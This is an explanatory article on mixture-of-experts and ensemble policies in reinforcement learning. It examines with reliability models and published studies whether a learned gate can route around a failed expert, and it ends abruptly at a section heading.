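# Mixture-of-experts and ensemble policies in reinforcement learning: does a learned gate protect against the failure of one component?

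## What is a mixture-of-experts policy, and what counts as a failure of one part?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action, then receives a number, the reward, and faces a new state. For a walking robot, the state might be the joint angles and speeds, the action a set of motor commands, and the reward the distance covered minus a penalty for energy use. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and today it is usually a neural network.

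A mixture-of-experts policy splits the rule for choosing actions among several smaller networks, called experts. Another network, the gate (often called a router), computes how much weight each expert gets in each state. People often call this arrangement robust because the other experts can take over if one fails. Whether they can depends a good deal on how the policy combines the experts' outputs and on what "fails" means, and papers differ on both.

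The agent tries to get a high return, which is the sum of its rewards over time. Singh (1992), in *Transfer of Learning by Composing Solutions of Elemental Sequential Tasks*, gives the usual form as the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. A value function gives the expected return from each state. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. These definitions matter for failures because a wrong action can lower the return by far more than the reward of one step. For example, a robot that misplaces a foot may spend the next hundred steps on the ground.

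### How the outputs combine

Many policies are random: π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. A mixture policy adds up the experts' probabilities, each multiplied by its weight:

π(a|s) = Σᵢ gᵢ(s) πᵢ(a|s)

Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use this form for robot-control policies, with weights that are all positive and sum to one, and they read gᵢ(s) as the probability of activating expert i. A gate usually gets such weights from the softmax function. It computes a score xᵢ(s) for every expert and sets

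gᵢ(s) = exp(xᵢ(s)) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ(s))

A softmax weight can be tiny but never zero. An expert whose score is 5 lower than the top-scoring expert's still gets about 0.7% of that expert's weight.

To act, the agent draws an expert at random according to the gate's weights, then draws an action from that expert. *Information Maximizing Curriculum* (2023) describes this procedure for policies that learn by imitation. A single expert therefore controls each step. If the gate gives a broken expert a weight of 0.2, that expert controls one step in five on average, and the chance that it acts at least once in ten steps with the same weights is about 89%.

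Many robot controllers use a formula that looks almost identical and behaves differently:

a(s) = Σᵢ gᵢ(s) aᵢ(s)

Here the sum is over actions, so at every step the robot executes a weighted average of all the experts' commands. In *MPC-Net*, Carius, Farshidian and Hutter (2020) built a controller of this kind for a four-legged robot, but trained it to imitate a model-based planner instead of using reinforcement learning. Suppose the right command for some joint is 0, and every expert outputs 0 except a broken one, which has weight 0.2 and always outputs 10. The mixture policy sends 10 on about one step in five, while the averaging policy sends 2 at every step. The mean command is the same, but a robot that can tolerate a small constant error may not tolerate an occasional large one, or the reverse.

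Averaging can also go wrong when every expert works properly. Carius and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that a robot can pass equally well on the left or the right. A single network forced to interpolate between the two routes can produce a catastrophe, which they offer as a reason for having several experts, since each can imitate one route. This only helps if the gate commits to one expert, because weighting two good experts equally produces the same straight line into the obstacle.

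Both formulas are forms of soft mixing, in which every expert contributes in proportion to its weight. Hard routing uses only the one or few experts that the gate ranks highest. In *SMoSE*, Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2024) trained such a policy by reinforcement learning on six simulated bodies, including a two-legged walker and a swimmer. Their gate computes softmax weights for eight experts, then replaces the largest with 1 and the rest with 0. The purpose was to make a policy simple enough for a person to read, so each expert is a single matrix that multiplies the state. On the walker, each decision uses 360 of the policy's 1,872 parameters. Under this scheme, a broken expert affects the action only when the gate selects it, and it then determines the whole action. Terms vary between papers. *Mixture of Experts for Decentralized Generative AI and Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Wang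 and colleagues, 2025), a survey of uses in wireless networks, calls soft mixing "dense gating", selecting a subset of experts "sparse gating", and selecting a single expert "hard gating".

A voting ensemble has no gate. Each member learns the whole task, typically from different data or a different random start, and a fixed rule combines their outputs. The rule is a majority vote when the actions are a short list of options and an average when they are continuous. If five members vote between left and right and one is stuck on left, right still wins whenever three of the other four choose it. Because the rule is fixed, training cannot get the combination wrong, and for some voting schemes researchers can prove how many bad members the vote will tolerate. Any member of a voting ensemble could, in principle, run the robot alone, whereas an expert in a mixture may have learned only the part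 of the task that the gate sent to it.

### A design for dividing a task

*Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) presented a system of separate networks, each of which learns to handle a subset of the training cases. This division of labour was originally meant to prevent interference between subtasks. When a single network learns several subtasks, the corrections for one disturb what it has learned about another, so it learns slowly and generalises poorly. When a gate allocates each case to one or a few experts, a correction changes only those experts and the gate.

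Much depends on the error that training reduces. Earlier versions compared the desired output d with the blend of the experts' outputs oᵢ, each with its share pᵢ:

E = ‖d − Σᵢ pᵢ oᵢ‖²

Under this rule each expert learns to cancel whatever error the others leave. Jacobs and colleagues replaced it with the average of the experts' separate errors:

E = Σᵢ pᵢ ‖d − oᵢ‖²

Each expert now has to produce the complete output by itself, and the experts compete for cases. (A logarithmic variant worked even better in their simulations.) They made the change to get cleaner specialisation, but it also affects what happens when an expert is lost. When experts have been trained on their blended output and one is removed, the others keep correcting an error that is no longer there. Experts trained to compete each give a complete answer, at least on the kinds of input they have learned.

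Their test was a vowel-recognition task with recordings from 75 speakers. A mixture of four experts needed an average of 1,124 passes through the data, about half the 2,209 needed by an ordinary network with a similar number of parameters. Both reached 90% accuracy on new speakers. In every simulation with four or eight experts, all but two or three experts ended with a weight of almost zero on all inputs. This was fine for their purpose, because the task needed only those two or three.

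*A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, a conference paper by Jacobs and Jordan from the same period, applied the idea to a simulated two-joint robot arm carrying loads of different mass. The gate received the identity of the load, and the six experts divided the work into light, medium and heavy loads. The paper likens this to gain scheduling, in which engineers design several control laws for a machine and switch among them as its operating conditions change. A control law designed for heavy loads is not a backup for one designed for light loads.

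The vowel and robot-arm experiments used supervised learning, in which the trainer supplies the correct output. Singh applied the gate to reinforcement learning in 1992, with experts that learn Q-values. His simulated robot moved about an 8-by-8 grid and had to visit one of three places, or several in a set order. The gate received the task command and a record of the subtasks already done, and picked one expert at each step.

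Two years later Anderson and Hong, in *Reinforcement Learning with Modular Neural Networks for Control*, tried a gated form of Q-learning on a standard task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. With four experts and a trainable gate, the system failed 2,365 times on average before it learned to keep the pole up. A single network failed 2,532 times, and Anderson and Hong judged the modular version no better. They suspected that the task was too symmetrical to need dividing. The gate left at least one expert unused in each of the 30 training runs. It used one expert in 13 runs, two in 14, and three in 3.

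An expert with a weight near zero receives almost no correction, so it stops learning early and should not be counted as a spare. In those 13 runs, the policy was in effect a single network with some unused parts attached. Later papers call the extreme form expert collapse, and Vincze and colleagues add a penalty for uneven use to their training to reduce it. The penalty spreads work across the experts but does not make any two of them able to do the same job.

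Some later designs come closer to redundancy. Ren and colleagues wanted experts that offer different good solutions for the same state, and two experts that can both handle a state could replace each other there. But they wanted this variety for faster learning and wider exploration, and their preferred training rule updates only the expert whose action has the highest estimated Q-value, because updating all of them made the experts too alike. *Robust Exploration in Directed Controller Synthesis via Reinforcement Learning with Soft Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) mixes experts that guide a search for a controller, as a hedge against experts that have overfitted, meaning that they do well on their training problems and badly elsewhere. A formula sets each expert's weight from its record on problems with similar parameters and its confidence at the initial state, and the weights then stay fixed.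 This design therefore lacks the state-by-state learned gate on which the usual robustness claim rests.

### Kinds of failure

*Dependability and its Threats* (Avizienis, Laprie and Randell), a taxonomy from dependable computing, defines a service failure as an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service, either because the system does not comply with its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe the system's function. The taxonomy also allows the "user" of a system to be another system, so an expert's service can be read as supplying a suitable action to whatever combines the experts' outputs. An expert can then fail without the policy failing, and the robustness claim is that the policy usually does not fail when an expert does.

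The table sorts failures by what the rest of the policy receives from the failed part. The examples are invented, and all involve a walking robot with separate experts for flat ground, stairs and slopes.

| Failure | Example | What the rest of the policy receives |
|---|---|---|
| Silent expert | The program that runs the stairs expert crashes | Nothing, or a default such as zero |
| Stuck output | The slope expert repeats its last command whatever the state | A valid command, unrelated to the state |
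| Corrupted training data | A mislabelled sensor in the training recordings taught the stairs expert to lift the wrong leg | A plausible, wrong command |
| Wrong outside the training range | The flat-ground expert meets ice for the first time | A plausible command that does not suit the ground |
| Unreachable on a network | The stairs expert runs on another computer and the radio link drops | Nothing, or a command that arrives too late |
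| Gate failure | On flat ground the gate gives nearly all the weight to the stairs expert | A command that would be right somewhere else |

The expert on ice falls under the second source in the taxonomy. It does what it was trained to do, but no expert's training data included ice. The unreachable expert works correctly, so the remedy is a better link or a local copy. This case will matter more as designers spread experts over separate devices, which Xu and colleagues present as an advantage of the architecture in wireless networks.

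These failures differ greatly in how easily a monitor can detect them. A timer is enough to detect a missing output. Detecting a stuck output requires comparing outputs over several steps, and even then a repeated command may be correct, for example when the robot is standing still. A plausible wrong command passes any check on format or range, and may become apparent only when the robot starts to fall.

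Once a failed expert has been identified, the standard remedy is masking, which changes its weight from gᵢ to zero and divides each of the other weights by 1 − gᵢ so that they again sum to one. Suppose an averaging policy gives a silent expert a weight of 0.6 and a healthy one 0.4. If the software treats the silence as zero, the robot gets 40% of the healthy expert's command. Masking restores it to 100%, which is useful if that command suits the state and possibly harmful if it does not. When hard routing selects a single expert, every other weight is already zero, so the system cannot rescale them and has to switch to the expert with the next-highest gate score.

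Gate failure is easy to confuse with expert failure, since the robot falls over either way. One test is to check what action each expert would have output in that state. If none of the actions was acceptable, no gate could have helped. If at least one was acceptable but the gate put the weight elsewhere, the gate failed. Both can fail together, as when the stairs expert fails and the gate keeps choosing it even though the slope expert could have managed the stairs. In reliability engineering, a system's coverage is the probability that it switches to another component, given that the one in use has failed.

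Robotics papers also use "fault tolerance" to mean coping with damage to the robot's body, rather than with the failure of an expert or the gate. Suppose a motor in the robot's left knee burns out and the gate switches to an expert that trained on walking with a dead knee. The experts and the gate all still work. The damaged knee is another operating condition, like a heavier load on the arm in Jacobs and Jordan's experiment, and the mixture handles it by dividing the task as its designers intended. A good result of this kind is evidence about specialisation, but it doesn't show what would happen if the dead-knee expert itself failed. A fault in the body can still make the experts fail. If none of them trained with a dead knee, the burnt-out motor puts them all outside their training range at once, and the gate has no sound expert to select. This is a correlated failure, in which several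 experts fail on the same inputs more often than they would if their failures were independent.

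## How much protection can several experts give against the loss of one?

Another expert can make up for a failed one only if it can do the failed expert's work in the current state, it has not failed too, the system detects the failure and switches to it in time, and the component that does the switching, usually the gate, still works. The same conditions apply to any system with spare parts. Most of the evidence on how often spares fail together comes from software engineering, where researchers began measuring it in the 1980s. Very little comes from reinforcement learning.

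### A small reliability model

Suppose a policy uses hard routing, so the gate picks one expert, and a second expert can stand in for it. Each expert fails with probability p in a situation drawn at random from those the policy meets, and we assume for now that the two fail independently. When the chosen expert fails, the system switches to the other with probability c, called the coverage. The gate fails with probability q, and when it does, the whole policy fails.

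When the gate works, the policy can succeed in two ways. Either the chosen expert works, with probability 1 − p, or it fails, the system diverts and the stand-in works, with probability p × c × (1 − p). So

P(success) = (1 − q)(1 − p)(1 + pc)

Suppose p = 0.05, so that a single policy as reliable as one expert fails 5% of the time. With a coverage of 0.6 and a perfect gate, two experts reduce this to 2.15%. Of that, 2 percentage points are cases in which the system never switched away from the failed expert, and 0.15 points are cases in which it switched but the second expert failed too. A third expert could therefore remove at most 0.15 points, whereas perfect coverage with the same two experts would reduce the failure rate to 0.25%.

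If the gate fails 1% of the time, the policy's failure rate goes back up to 3.13%. The benefit vanishes at

q = pc / (1 + pc)

which is about 2.9% here. This break-even point is always below p, so the gate has to be more reliable than the experts it chooses among. It also falls as the experts improve: with p = 0.01 and the same coverage, the gate can fail at most 0.6% of the time before the mixture does worse than a single policy.

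The comparison assumes that a single policy and an expert are equally reliable. Specialisation may well make each expert better at its own part of the task than a single network, which lowers p. But that improvement doesn't depend on one expert being able to replace another.

Coverage is an average over kinds of failure. In an invented example, half of an expert's failures are crashes, which a timer always catches. Another fifth are stuck outputs, which a monitor catches half the time. The rest are plausible but wrong commands, which nothing catches. Coverage is then 0.5 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.6. *Computer systems*, a thesis on reliability modelling, also calculates coverage from the frequencies of different errors, and includes faults in the recovery hardware.

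Keeping a component in use after a fault that may have been temporary can also make the whole system less reliable. Dugan and Trivedi (1989), in *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Faulttolerant Systems*, found that this can happen in computers unless error detection is nearly perfect, because the fault may still be there and the next error may go unnoticed. The choice of whether to keep using a component also arises when an expert's output freezes for a second and then resumes.

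A gate that diverts too readily will also sometimes switch from a sound expert to an unsuitable one, which is a gate failure in the model. If a change to the gate raises coverage from 0.6 to 0.9 but raises gate failures from 1% to 2.5%, the policy fails slightly more often, 3.21% of the time instead of 3.13%.

### Why separately made parts fail together

For some faults, independence is a fair assumption. If two experts run on separate computers, a crash on one barely changes the chance of a crash on the other. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, from a team led by NASA, says that hardware parts wear out independently, so spares can make a system much more reliable. It adds that this does not automatically hold for software, where the faults lie in the design. An expert that learned the wrong thing in training is closer to the software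 case.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why design faults coincide even when the designers never talk to each other. They imagined drawing programs at random from all the versions that programmers might write to one specification. Some inputs are harder than others, and θ(x) is the proportion of versions that fail on input x. A version drawn at random then fails with probability

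p = E[θ(x)]

where E is the average over the inputs that the system meets in use. Two versions drawn separately both fail on input x with probability θ(x)², so overall

P(both fail) = E[θ(x)²] = p² + Var[θ(x)]

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, two versions fail together with probability greater than p², even if their developers worked independently. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, equally likely condition. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails on 26% of tosses instead of 25%.

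With experts the excess can be much larger. Suppose every expert succeeds on the same 90% of states and has an even chance of failing on each of the other 10%. Then p = 0.05, as before, but two experts fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025, ten times the 0.0025 that independence predicts. A majority vote of three experts is wrong half the time in the hard states, so it fails on 5% of all states, as often as a single expert, and adding more voters doesn't help. If the experts failed independently, a vote of three would fail on only 0.7% of states.

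The main numerical example in Eckhardt and Lee is milder. Their hypothetical programs fail on about 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than 10% of versions to fail. A majority vote of five then cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 100. If failures were independent, the factor would be more than 100,000. Voting increases the failure rate on inputs where more than half of the versions fail. If 60% of versions fail on some input, a vote of three fails there about 65% of the time, and a larger vote fails more often.

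### Measurements on software

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working from the same specification, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a version of the same program without discussing it with one another. The program had to read simulated radar data, check fifteen mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and recorded a failure whenever any of a version's 241 outputs differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

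Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed at once. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

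A shared education doesn't seem to explain the coincident failures, since each common fault in the preliminary analysis involved students from both universities. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The students also gave very similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest, as one would expect if coincident failures come from inputs that are hard for everyone.

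The result drew strong criticism from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of multi-version programming and a co-author of the dependability taxonomy, and from three of his former students. They objected that the programmers were students working casually on a small problem, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also cited a UCLA study with a stricter development process, which found only one identical pair among 82 faults.

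Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can still make two programs fail on the same input. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) later analysed how this happens. The UCLA study had not reported whether failures coincided. The group that analysed a NASA-led experiment, with 20 versions from four universities, had reported this and had also rejected independence. That group included John Kelly, one of the critics.

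They only partly answered the criticism about using students, by pointing out that the critics' experiments used students too. They also mentioned one participant with over ten years of professional experience, whose program shared failures with one written by a student with no such experience. But one programmer is weak evidence about professionals in general.

Redundancy still helped even though failures were correlated. In Knight and Leveson's data, a single version failed on 0.07% of inputs on average and a group of three on 0.004%, about 17 times fewer. If failures had been independent, the group would have failed on about 0.0001%. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for this program, and that reliability estimates that assume it may therefore be too optimistic.

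In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Of the 69 programs they requested, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs even though different agents had written them in different programming languages. The most common mistake was computing the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

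Majority voting reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131 across all possible groups of three programs. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence for the method, but 27 of the 48 programs never failed, so about 60% of the groups contained at least two perfect programs and always had a correct majority. A single bad program accounted for more than half of the original average, and the others could usually outvote it. Voting couldn't correct a mistake that most of a group shared, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

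Experts in a mixture are only loosely comparable to these programs, but several of the conditions that made the programs fail together also apply to experts. Experts typically learn in the same simulator and from the same reward, so an error in either can mislead all of them, much as an ambiguous specification misleads every programmer. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software* analyses how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but can also make the versions less diverse. Repeated training on the same scenarios could plausibly do the same to experts, by removing the failures peculiar to each and leaving the ones they share.

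### Do reinforcement-learning policies fail together?

A direct test would be to train several policies separately, run them from the same starting states, and count how often they fail from the same state. The closest published measurements do not do all of this.

*Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) compares policies trained to reach goals under identical settings except for the random seed. Their success rates ranged from about 26% to 67%. The seed evidently matters a great deal, but these rates don't show how often two policies fail on the same goals. Two policies at the ends of that range, tested on the same goals, could both fail on as few as 7% of them or as many as 33%. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 24%.

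For ensembles that average their members' estimates, the effect of shared errors is easy to calculate. If each of k agents makes errors with variance σ², *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Ensembles* (2020) notes that averaging reduces the variance to σ²/k when the errors are uncorrelated and gives no benefit when they are perfectly correlated. With a correlation of ρ between every pair, the variance of the average is

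σ² (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

Averaging five agents whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 leaves 60% of a single agent's error variance, compared with 20% if the errors were uncorrelated. However many agents there are, the variance never falls below ρσ², where ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors and σ² is the error variance of a single agent.

The best evidence of shared weaknesses comes from deliberate attacks. Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, studied policies that play Atari games. She computed a small change to the screen image that would mislead one policy, then applied it to a second policy that had learned the same game with a different algorithm designed to resist such changes. She measured damage on a scale from 0 (the policy's normal score) to 1 (the score from choosing the worst action every time). Damage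 to the second policy was 0.40 in RoadRunner, 0.76 in BankHeist and 1.0 in Pong. Random noise of the same size caused damage of between 0.02 and 0.06.

A spare policy trained with the second algorithm would therefore have given little protection against a change designed for the first, at least in BankHeist and Pong. But Korkmaz averaged over only ten episodes. An attacker also looks for the inputs on which a policy is weakest, so policies that share those weaknesses might still fail on different states in normal use.

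Researchers could measure this. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs, but most policies trained by reinforcement learning fail far more often than that. Two policies that each fail in 5% of episodes should fail together about 25 times in 10,000 episodes if their failures are independent, and about 250 times if difficulty varies as in the example of the hard states. A simulator could reveal a difference that large with fairly little compute.

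### Specialisation against redundancy

All of this assumes that the stand-in is capable of doing the job. In a mixture of experts it often isn't, because the gate has sent it different work. The model can include this if r is the probability that the stand-in fails, given that the chosen expert has failed. It may fail because it shares the fault or because it never learned this part of the task:

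P(success) = (1 − q)[(1 − p) + pc(1 − r)]

With p = 0.05 and c = 0.6 as before, the results are:

| When the chosen expert has failed, the stand-in | Policy failure, perfect gate | Policy failure, gate fails 1% of the time | Break-even gate failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails independently (r = 0.05) | 2.15% | 3.13% | 2.9% |
| fails half the time (r = 0.5) | 3.50% | 4.47% | 1.6% |
| always fails (r = 1) | 5.00% | 5.95% | 0% |

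The last row describes an expert that is the only one able to handle its region. In that case, the gate gives no protection and adds another way for the policy to fail. Knight and Leveson note in a footnote that redundancy can lower a system's reliability because there are more components to fail. Suppose a walking robot has to cross flat ground, stairs and a slope in one trip, with a separate expert for each. If each expert has a 5% chance of crashing during the trip and none can replace another, about 14% of trips fail, compared with 5% for a single policy that has the same chance of crashing as one expert.

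The usual statistics of joint failure can hide this. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two versions that fail on separate sets of inputs are negatively dependent, meaning that they fail together less often than independent versions would. A flat-ground expert and a stairs expert may show this pattern when tested on all kinds of terrain, so they seem like ideal backups for each other. But if the stairs expert crashes halfway up a staircase, the flat-ground expert can't help, because it fails on stairs. To find r, researchers have to consider only the states that the gate sends to a given expert, for instance by disabling that expert and running the policy.

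Designers can give the experts overlapping skills, but each expert then has more to learn. If n experts share the states evenly and m of them must be able to handle each state, every expert has to learn to handle a fraction m/n of the states. With eight experts, raising m from one to two raises each expert's share from an eighth to a quarter. The experts then need to be larger, or they will have more of the interference between subtasks that Jacobs and colleagues divided the task to avoid.

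Training every expert on the data that all of them collect may not create much overlap. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) examines ensembles whose members explore separately and learn from a shared pool of experience, and reports that this hurts their performance. It proposes that each member learns inefficiently from the others' data, which makes up most of the pool. Those members were all learning the whole task. A specialist that never acts in another's region would have no data of its own from there, so it would probably find it even harder to learn to take over.

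*SEERL* (2020), which trains ensembles of policies for reinforcement learning, concludes that an ensemble needs some diversity but that too much does not help. In its experiments, some of the comparison ensembles had members whose choices of action barely overlapped, and a majority vote among them could not find a good action.

A designer might therefore duplicate only the experts whose loss would be most dangerous. Knight and Leveson expected software projects to do something similar, because few could afford to write everything two or three times. For the walking robot, the designer could train a second stairs expert separately from the first and have no spare for flat ground. The second expert would take over if the first crashed, though both might fail on the same unusually steep staircase.

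## How would a learned gate come to avoid a failed expert?

Coverage, which the reliability model took as given, comes mostly from the gate in a mixture-of-experts policy. Designers usually train the gate together with the experts to increase the return, rather than programming it to look for failures. Whether the gate shifts control away from a failed expert therefore depends on what that training rewards and whether training is still running when the expert fails.

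### The learning signal

Consider a policy that draws an expert according to the gate's weights and then acts on that expert's choice. Let Qᵢ(s) be the expected return from acting on expert i's choice in state s and following the whole policy afterwards. The expected return from state s is the weighted average

V(s) = Σⱼ gⱼ(s) Qⱼ(s)

Training changes the scores xᵢ(s) that go into the softmax. Raising one expert's score increases its weight and reduces all the others, because the weights sum to one:

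∂gⱼ/∂xᵢ = gⱼ (1[i = j] − gᵢ)

Here 1[i = j] is 1 when i and j are the same expert and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by Qⱼ and adding up over the experts gives the effect on the return:

Σⱼ gⱼ (1[i = j] − gᵢ) Qⱼ = gᵢQᵢ − gᵢV = gᵢ(Qᵢ − V)

The policy gradient theorem gives the gradient of the return as the sum of these terms over all states, each weighted by how often the agent visits that state. An expert's score therefore rises in states where its choices do better than the policy's average and falls where they do worse.

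A gate that is still learning shifts weight away from a failed expert. Suppose three experts have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The first has failed, so acting on its choice has a Q-value of 0, while acting on either of the others' choices has a Q-value of 10. Then V = 3, and the signals for the three scores are −2.1, 1.4 and 0.7. One update with a step size of 0.1 changes the weights to about 0.63, 0.25 and 0.12. If the Q-values stay the same, V rises to about 3.7.

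*Actor-Critic based Improper Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses a gate whose experts are fixed controllers and which has a separate score for each controller in each state. Choosing a controller then works like choosing an action in an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, and following the exact gradient eventually moves all the weight in each state to the best controller there. Real gates estimate the gradient from experience and share parameters between states, so they have no such guarantee.

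Qᵢ also doesn't measure how well expert i would do alone. *Improper Reinforcement Learning with Gradient-based Policy Optimization* (2021) gives a queueing example in which the best mixture of controllers can outperform every controller in it. A gate can therefore do better by keeping some weight on an expert that would fail on its own.

The factor gᵢ makes the gate slow to reduce the weight of an expert that it has weighted heavily. Suppose there are two experts, a broken one worth 0 and a sound one worth 10. The signal for each score then has size 10g(1 − g), where g is the broken expert's weight. That is 2.1 when g = 0.7, but only 0.1 when g = 0.99. With exact gradients and the same step size as before, the broken expert's weight falls below one half after 2 updates from 0.7, about 55 from 0.99 and about 510 from 0.999. In practice the gate would probably need longer, since a policy that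 gives the sound expert a weight of 0.01 uses it on only one step in a hundred, and a walking robot could fall many times before the gate had learned enough.

For a policy that averages its experts' commands, the corresponding signal is gᵢ(aᵢ − a) times the slope of the value with respect to the command. It depends on whether a small move towards expert i's command would help. *Router Drift Control* (2026), which is about language models, derives a signal of the same form for hard routing. The scores of experts that aren't selected for an input get no signal from it. If the gate selects only one expert and rescales its weight to 1, the output equals that expert's output, so the difference is zero and the gate gets no signal either. Designers who want a single expert per step have to train the gate by another method, such as REINFORCE, which makes a choice more likely when a better-than-average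 return follows it.

### What a frozen gate does

Developers usually stop training a policy before they deploy it. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), also about language models, even considers freezing the gate while the rest of the model is still learning, because changing which experts it chooses can destabilise training. A frozen gate computes the same weights from the same input, whatever has happened to the experts.

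If the experts in the earlier averaging policy, with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, send a motor the commands 1.0, 0.8 and 0.9, the motor receives 0.95. If the first expert sticks at −1, the motor receives −0.45 and turns the wrong way. Masking the stuck expert gives (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.3, or about 0.83, which is close to the original command. With hard routing to the top expert, the motor would receive −1 for as long as the gate ranked the stuck expert first.

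Masking works well here because the other two experts happen to give similar commands. If they specialized in other terrain and output −0.3 and 0.1, the motor command would go from 0.65 before the failure to −0.17 after masking. Masking also requires a separate monitor to identify the stuck expert, because the gate did not learn to do this in training.

A failure can still change the output of a frozen gate by changing its input. A robot with a stuck expert may start to tilt within a few steps, and the gate then receives unusual joint angles. The new weights depend on what the gate learned about tilted robots. If the robot tilted during training mostly when it was on slopes, the gate will shift weight to the slope expert, even if that expert is stuck.

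### When rerouting can work

A frozen gate can reroute reliably only if its training included the failure or something like it, its input now shows that the failure has happened, and another expert can do the task.

Ordinary training exposes the gate to some failures. For example, a stairs expert trained on mislabelled data might lift the wrong leg. If the gate then trains on real stairs with a correct reward, that expert has low value there, and the gate learns to use something else. The same goes for any persistent weakness that shows up while the gate is learning. Ordinary training doesn't prepare the gate for a crash or a stuck output that first occurs afterward, because the gate learned its weights when that expert was healthy. Designers can add such failures to training on purpose, for instance by switching off experts at random, a method called expert dropout.

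Even then, the gate needs an input that distinguishes a broken expert from a working one. Suppose relying on the first expert gives a return of 12 when it works and 0 when it is broken, while the stand-in always gives 10. The first expert is broken in 10% of training episodes. If the gate's input is the same in both cases, it learns to choose the first expert, whose average return is 10.8, and the policy gets 0 whenever that expert is broken. Training would move the gate to the stand-in only if the first expert were broken in more than one episode in six. A gate whose input included a reliable fault signal could choose correctly each time, for an average return of 11.8.

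### Changing tasks and gate inputs

In the best-known study of gate inputs in reinforcement learning, the game changed without warning, but no expert failed. Willi, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Experts in a Mixture of RL settings*, trained agents on simplified versions of three Atari games, either all at once or one after another, going through the sequence twice. Each mixture had three experts, each a complete network. For comparison, they hard-coded a gate that gave every game its own expert. The table shows average scores over ten training runs, normalised against published results.

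| Policy | All games at once | In sequence | In reverse sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded gate | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Learned gate, soft mixing | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Single network | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Learned gate, hard routing | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.20 |

With all three games at once, the learned gate with soft mixing did as well as the hard-coded gate. It did much worse when the game changed only occasionally, although its experts had the same design and the gate was still learning. It had trouble retaining what it had learned about earlier games. Hard routing with a learned gate scored below the single network in every setting.

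Willi and colleagues report that adding the identity of the current game to the gate's input slightly lowered the score, from 0.53 to 0.47. (The headings in one of their tables give the opposite result, but they appear to be swapped, since another table lists 0.53 for the version without the identity.) Adding a measure of how abruptly the network's training updates had changed direction neither helped nor hurt. They also tried switching experts whenever this measure crossed a threshold, but a good threshold was hard to find. In one example, the policy switched twice during the first game, when nothing had changed.

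These were small games with only three experts, and adapting to a new game is a different problem from handling a broken expert. But the results show that a gate can receive the relevant information as input and still not learn to use it, and that a simple change detector can produce false alarms.

Later work with a richer gate gives more favourable results. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Aware Mixture of Experts for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to carry out household tasks in a text simulation, such as cleaning a mug and putting it in a coffee machine. The gate learns by REINFORCE and picks one of four experts at each step, using the current observation, the goal and the last five actions and observations. With all of these inputs, the agent completed 93.8% of test tasks, compared with 88.7% when the gate received only the current observation and 91.4%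 when it received only the recent history. It is uncertain how much the history contributes, because removing it lowered the success rate by 1.6 percentage points in one test and 4.6 in another.

A record of recent actions would also show a stuck output, so a gate of this kind could in principle learn to respond to one. But all the experts in these experiments worked, so the gate never had to respond to a failure.

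The gate still made mistakes. In a sample of 100 failed episodes, Yang and colleagues attribute 23% to rapid switching back and forth between experts and 18% to choosing the wrong expert. In one episode, a small change in the observation led the gate to switch experts while the agent was cleaning a mug, and the agent left the sink before the mug was clean.

The training penalises every change of expert to reduce such switching. The penalty cut the number of switches from about 36 to 8 per episode and raised the success rate from 85.2% to 93.8%. It might cause trouble after a failure, though, because it trains the gate to stay with the current expert, which is wrong if that expert has just broken.

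### Expert collapse

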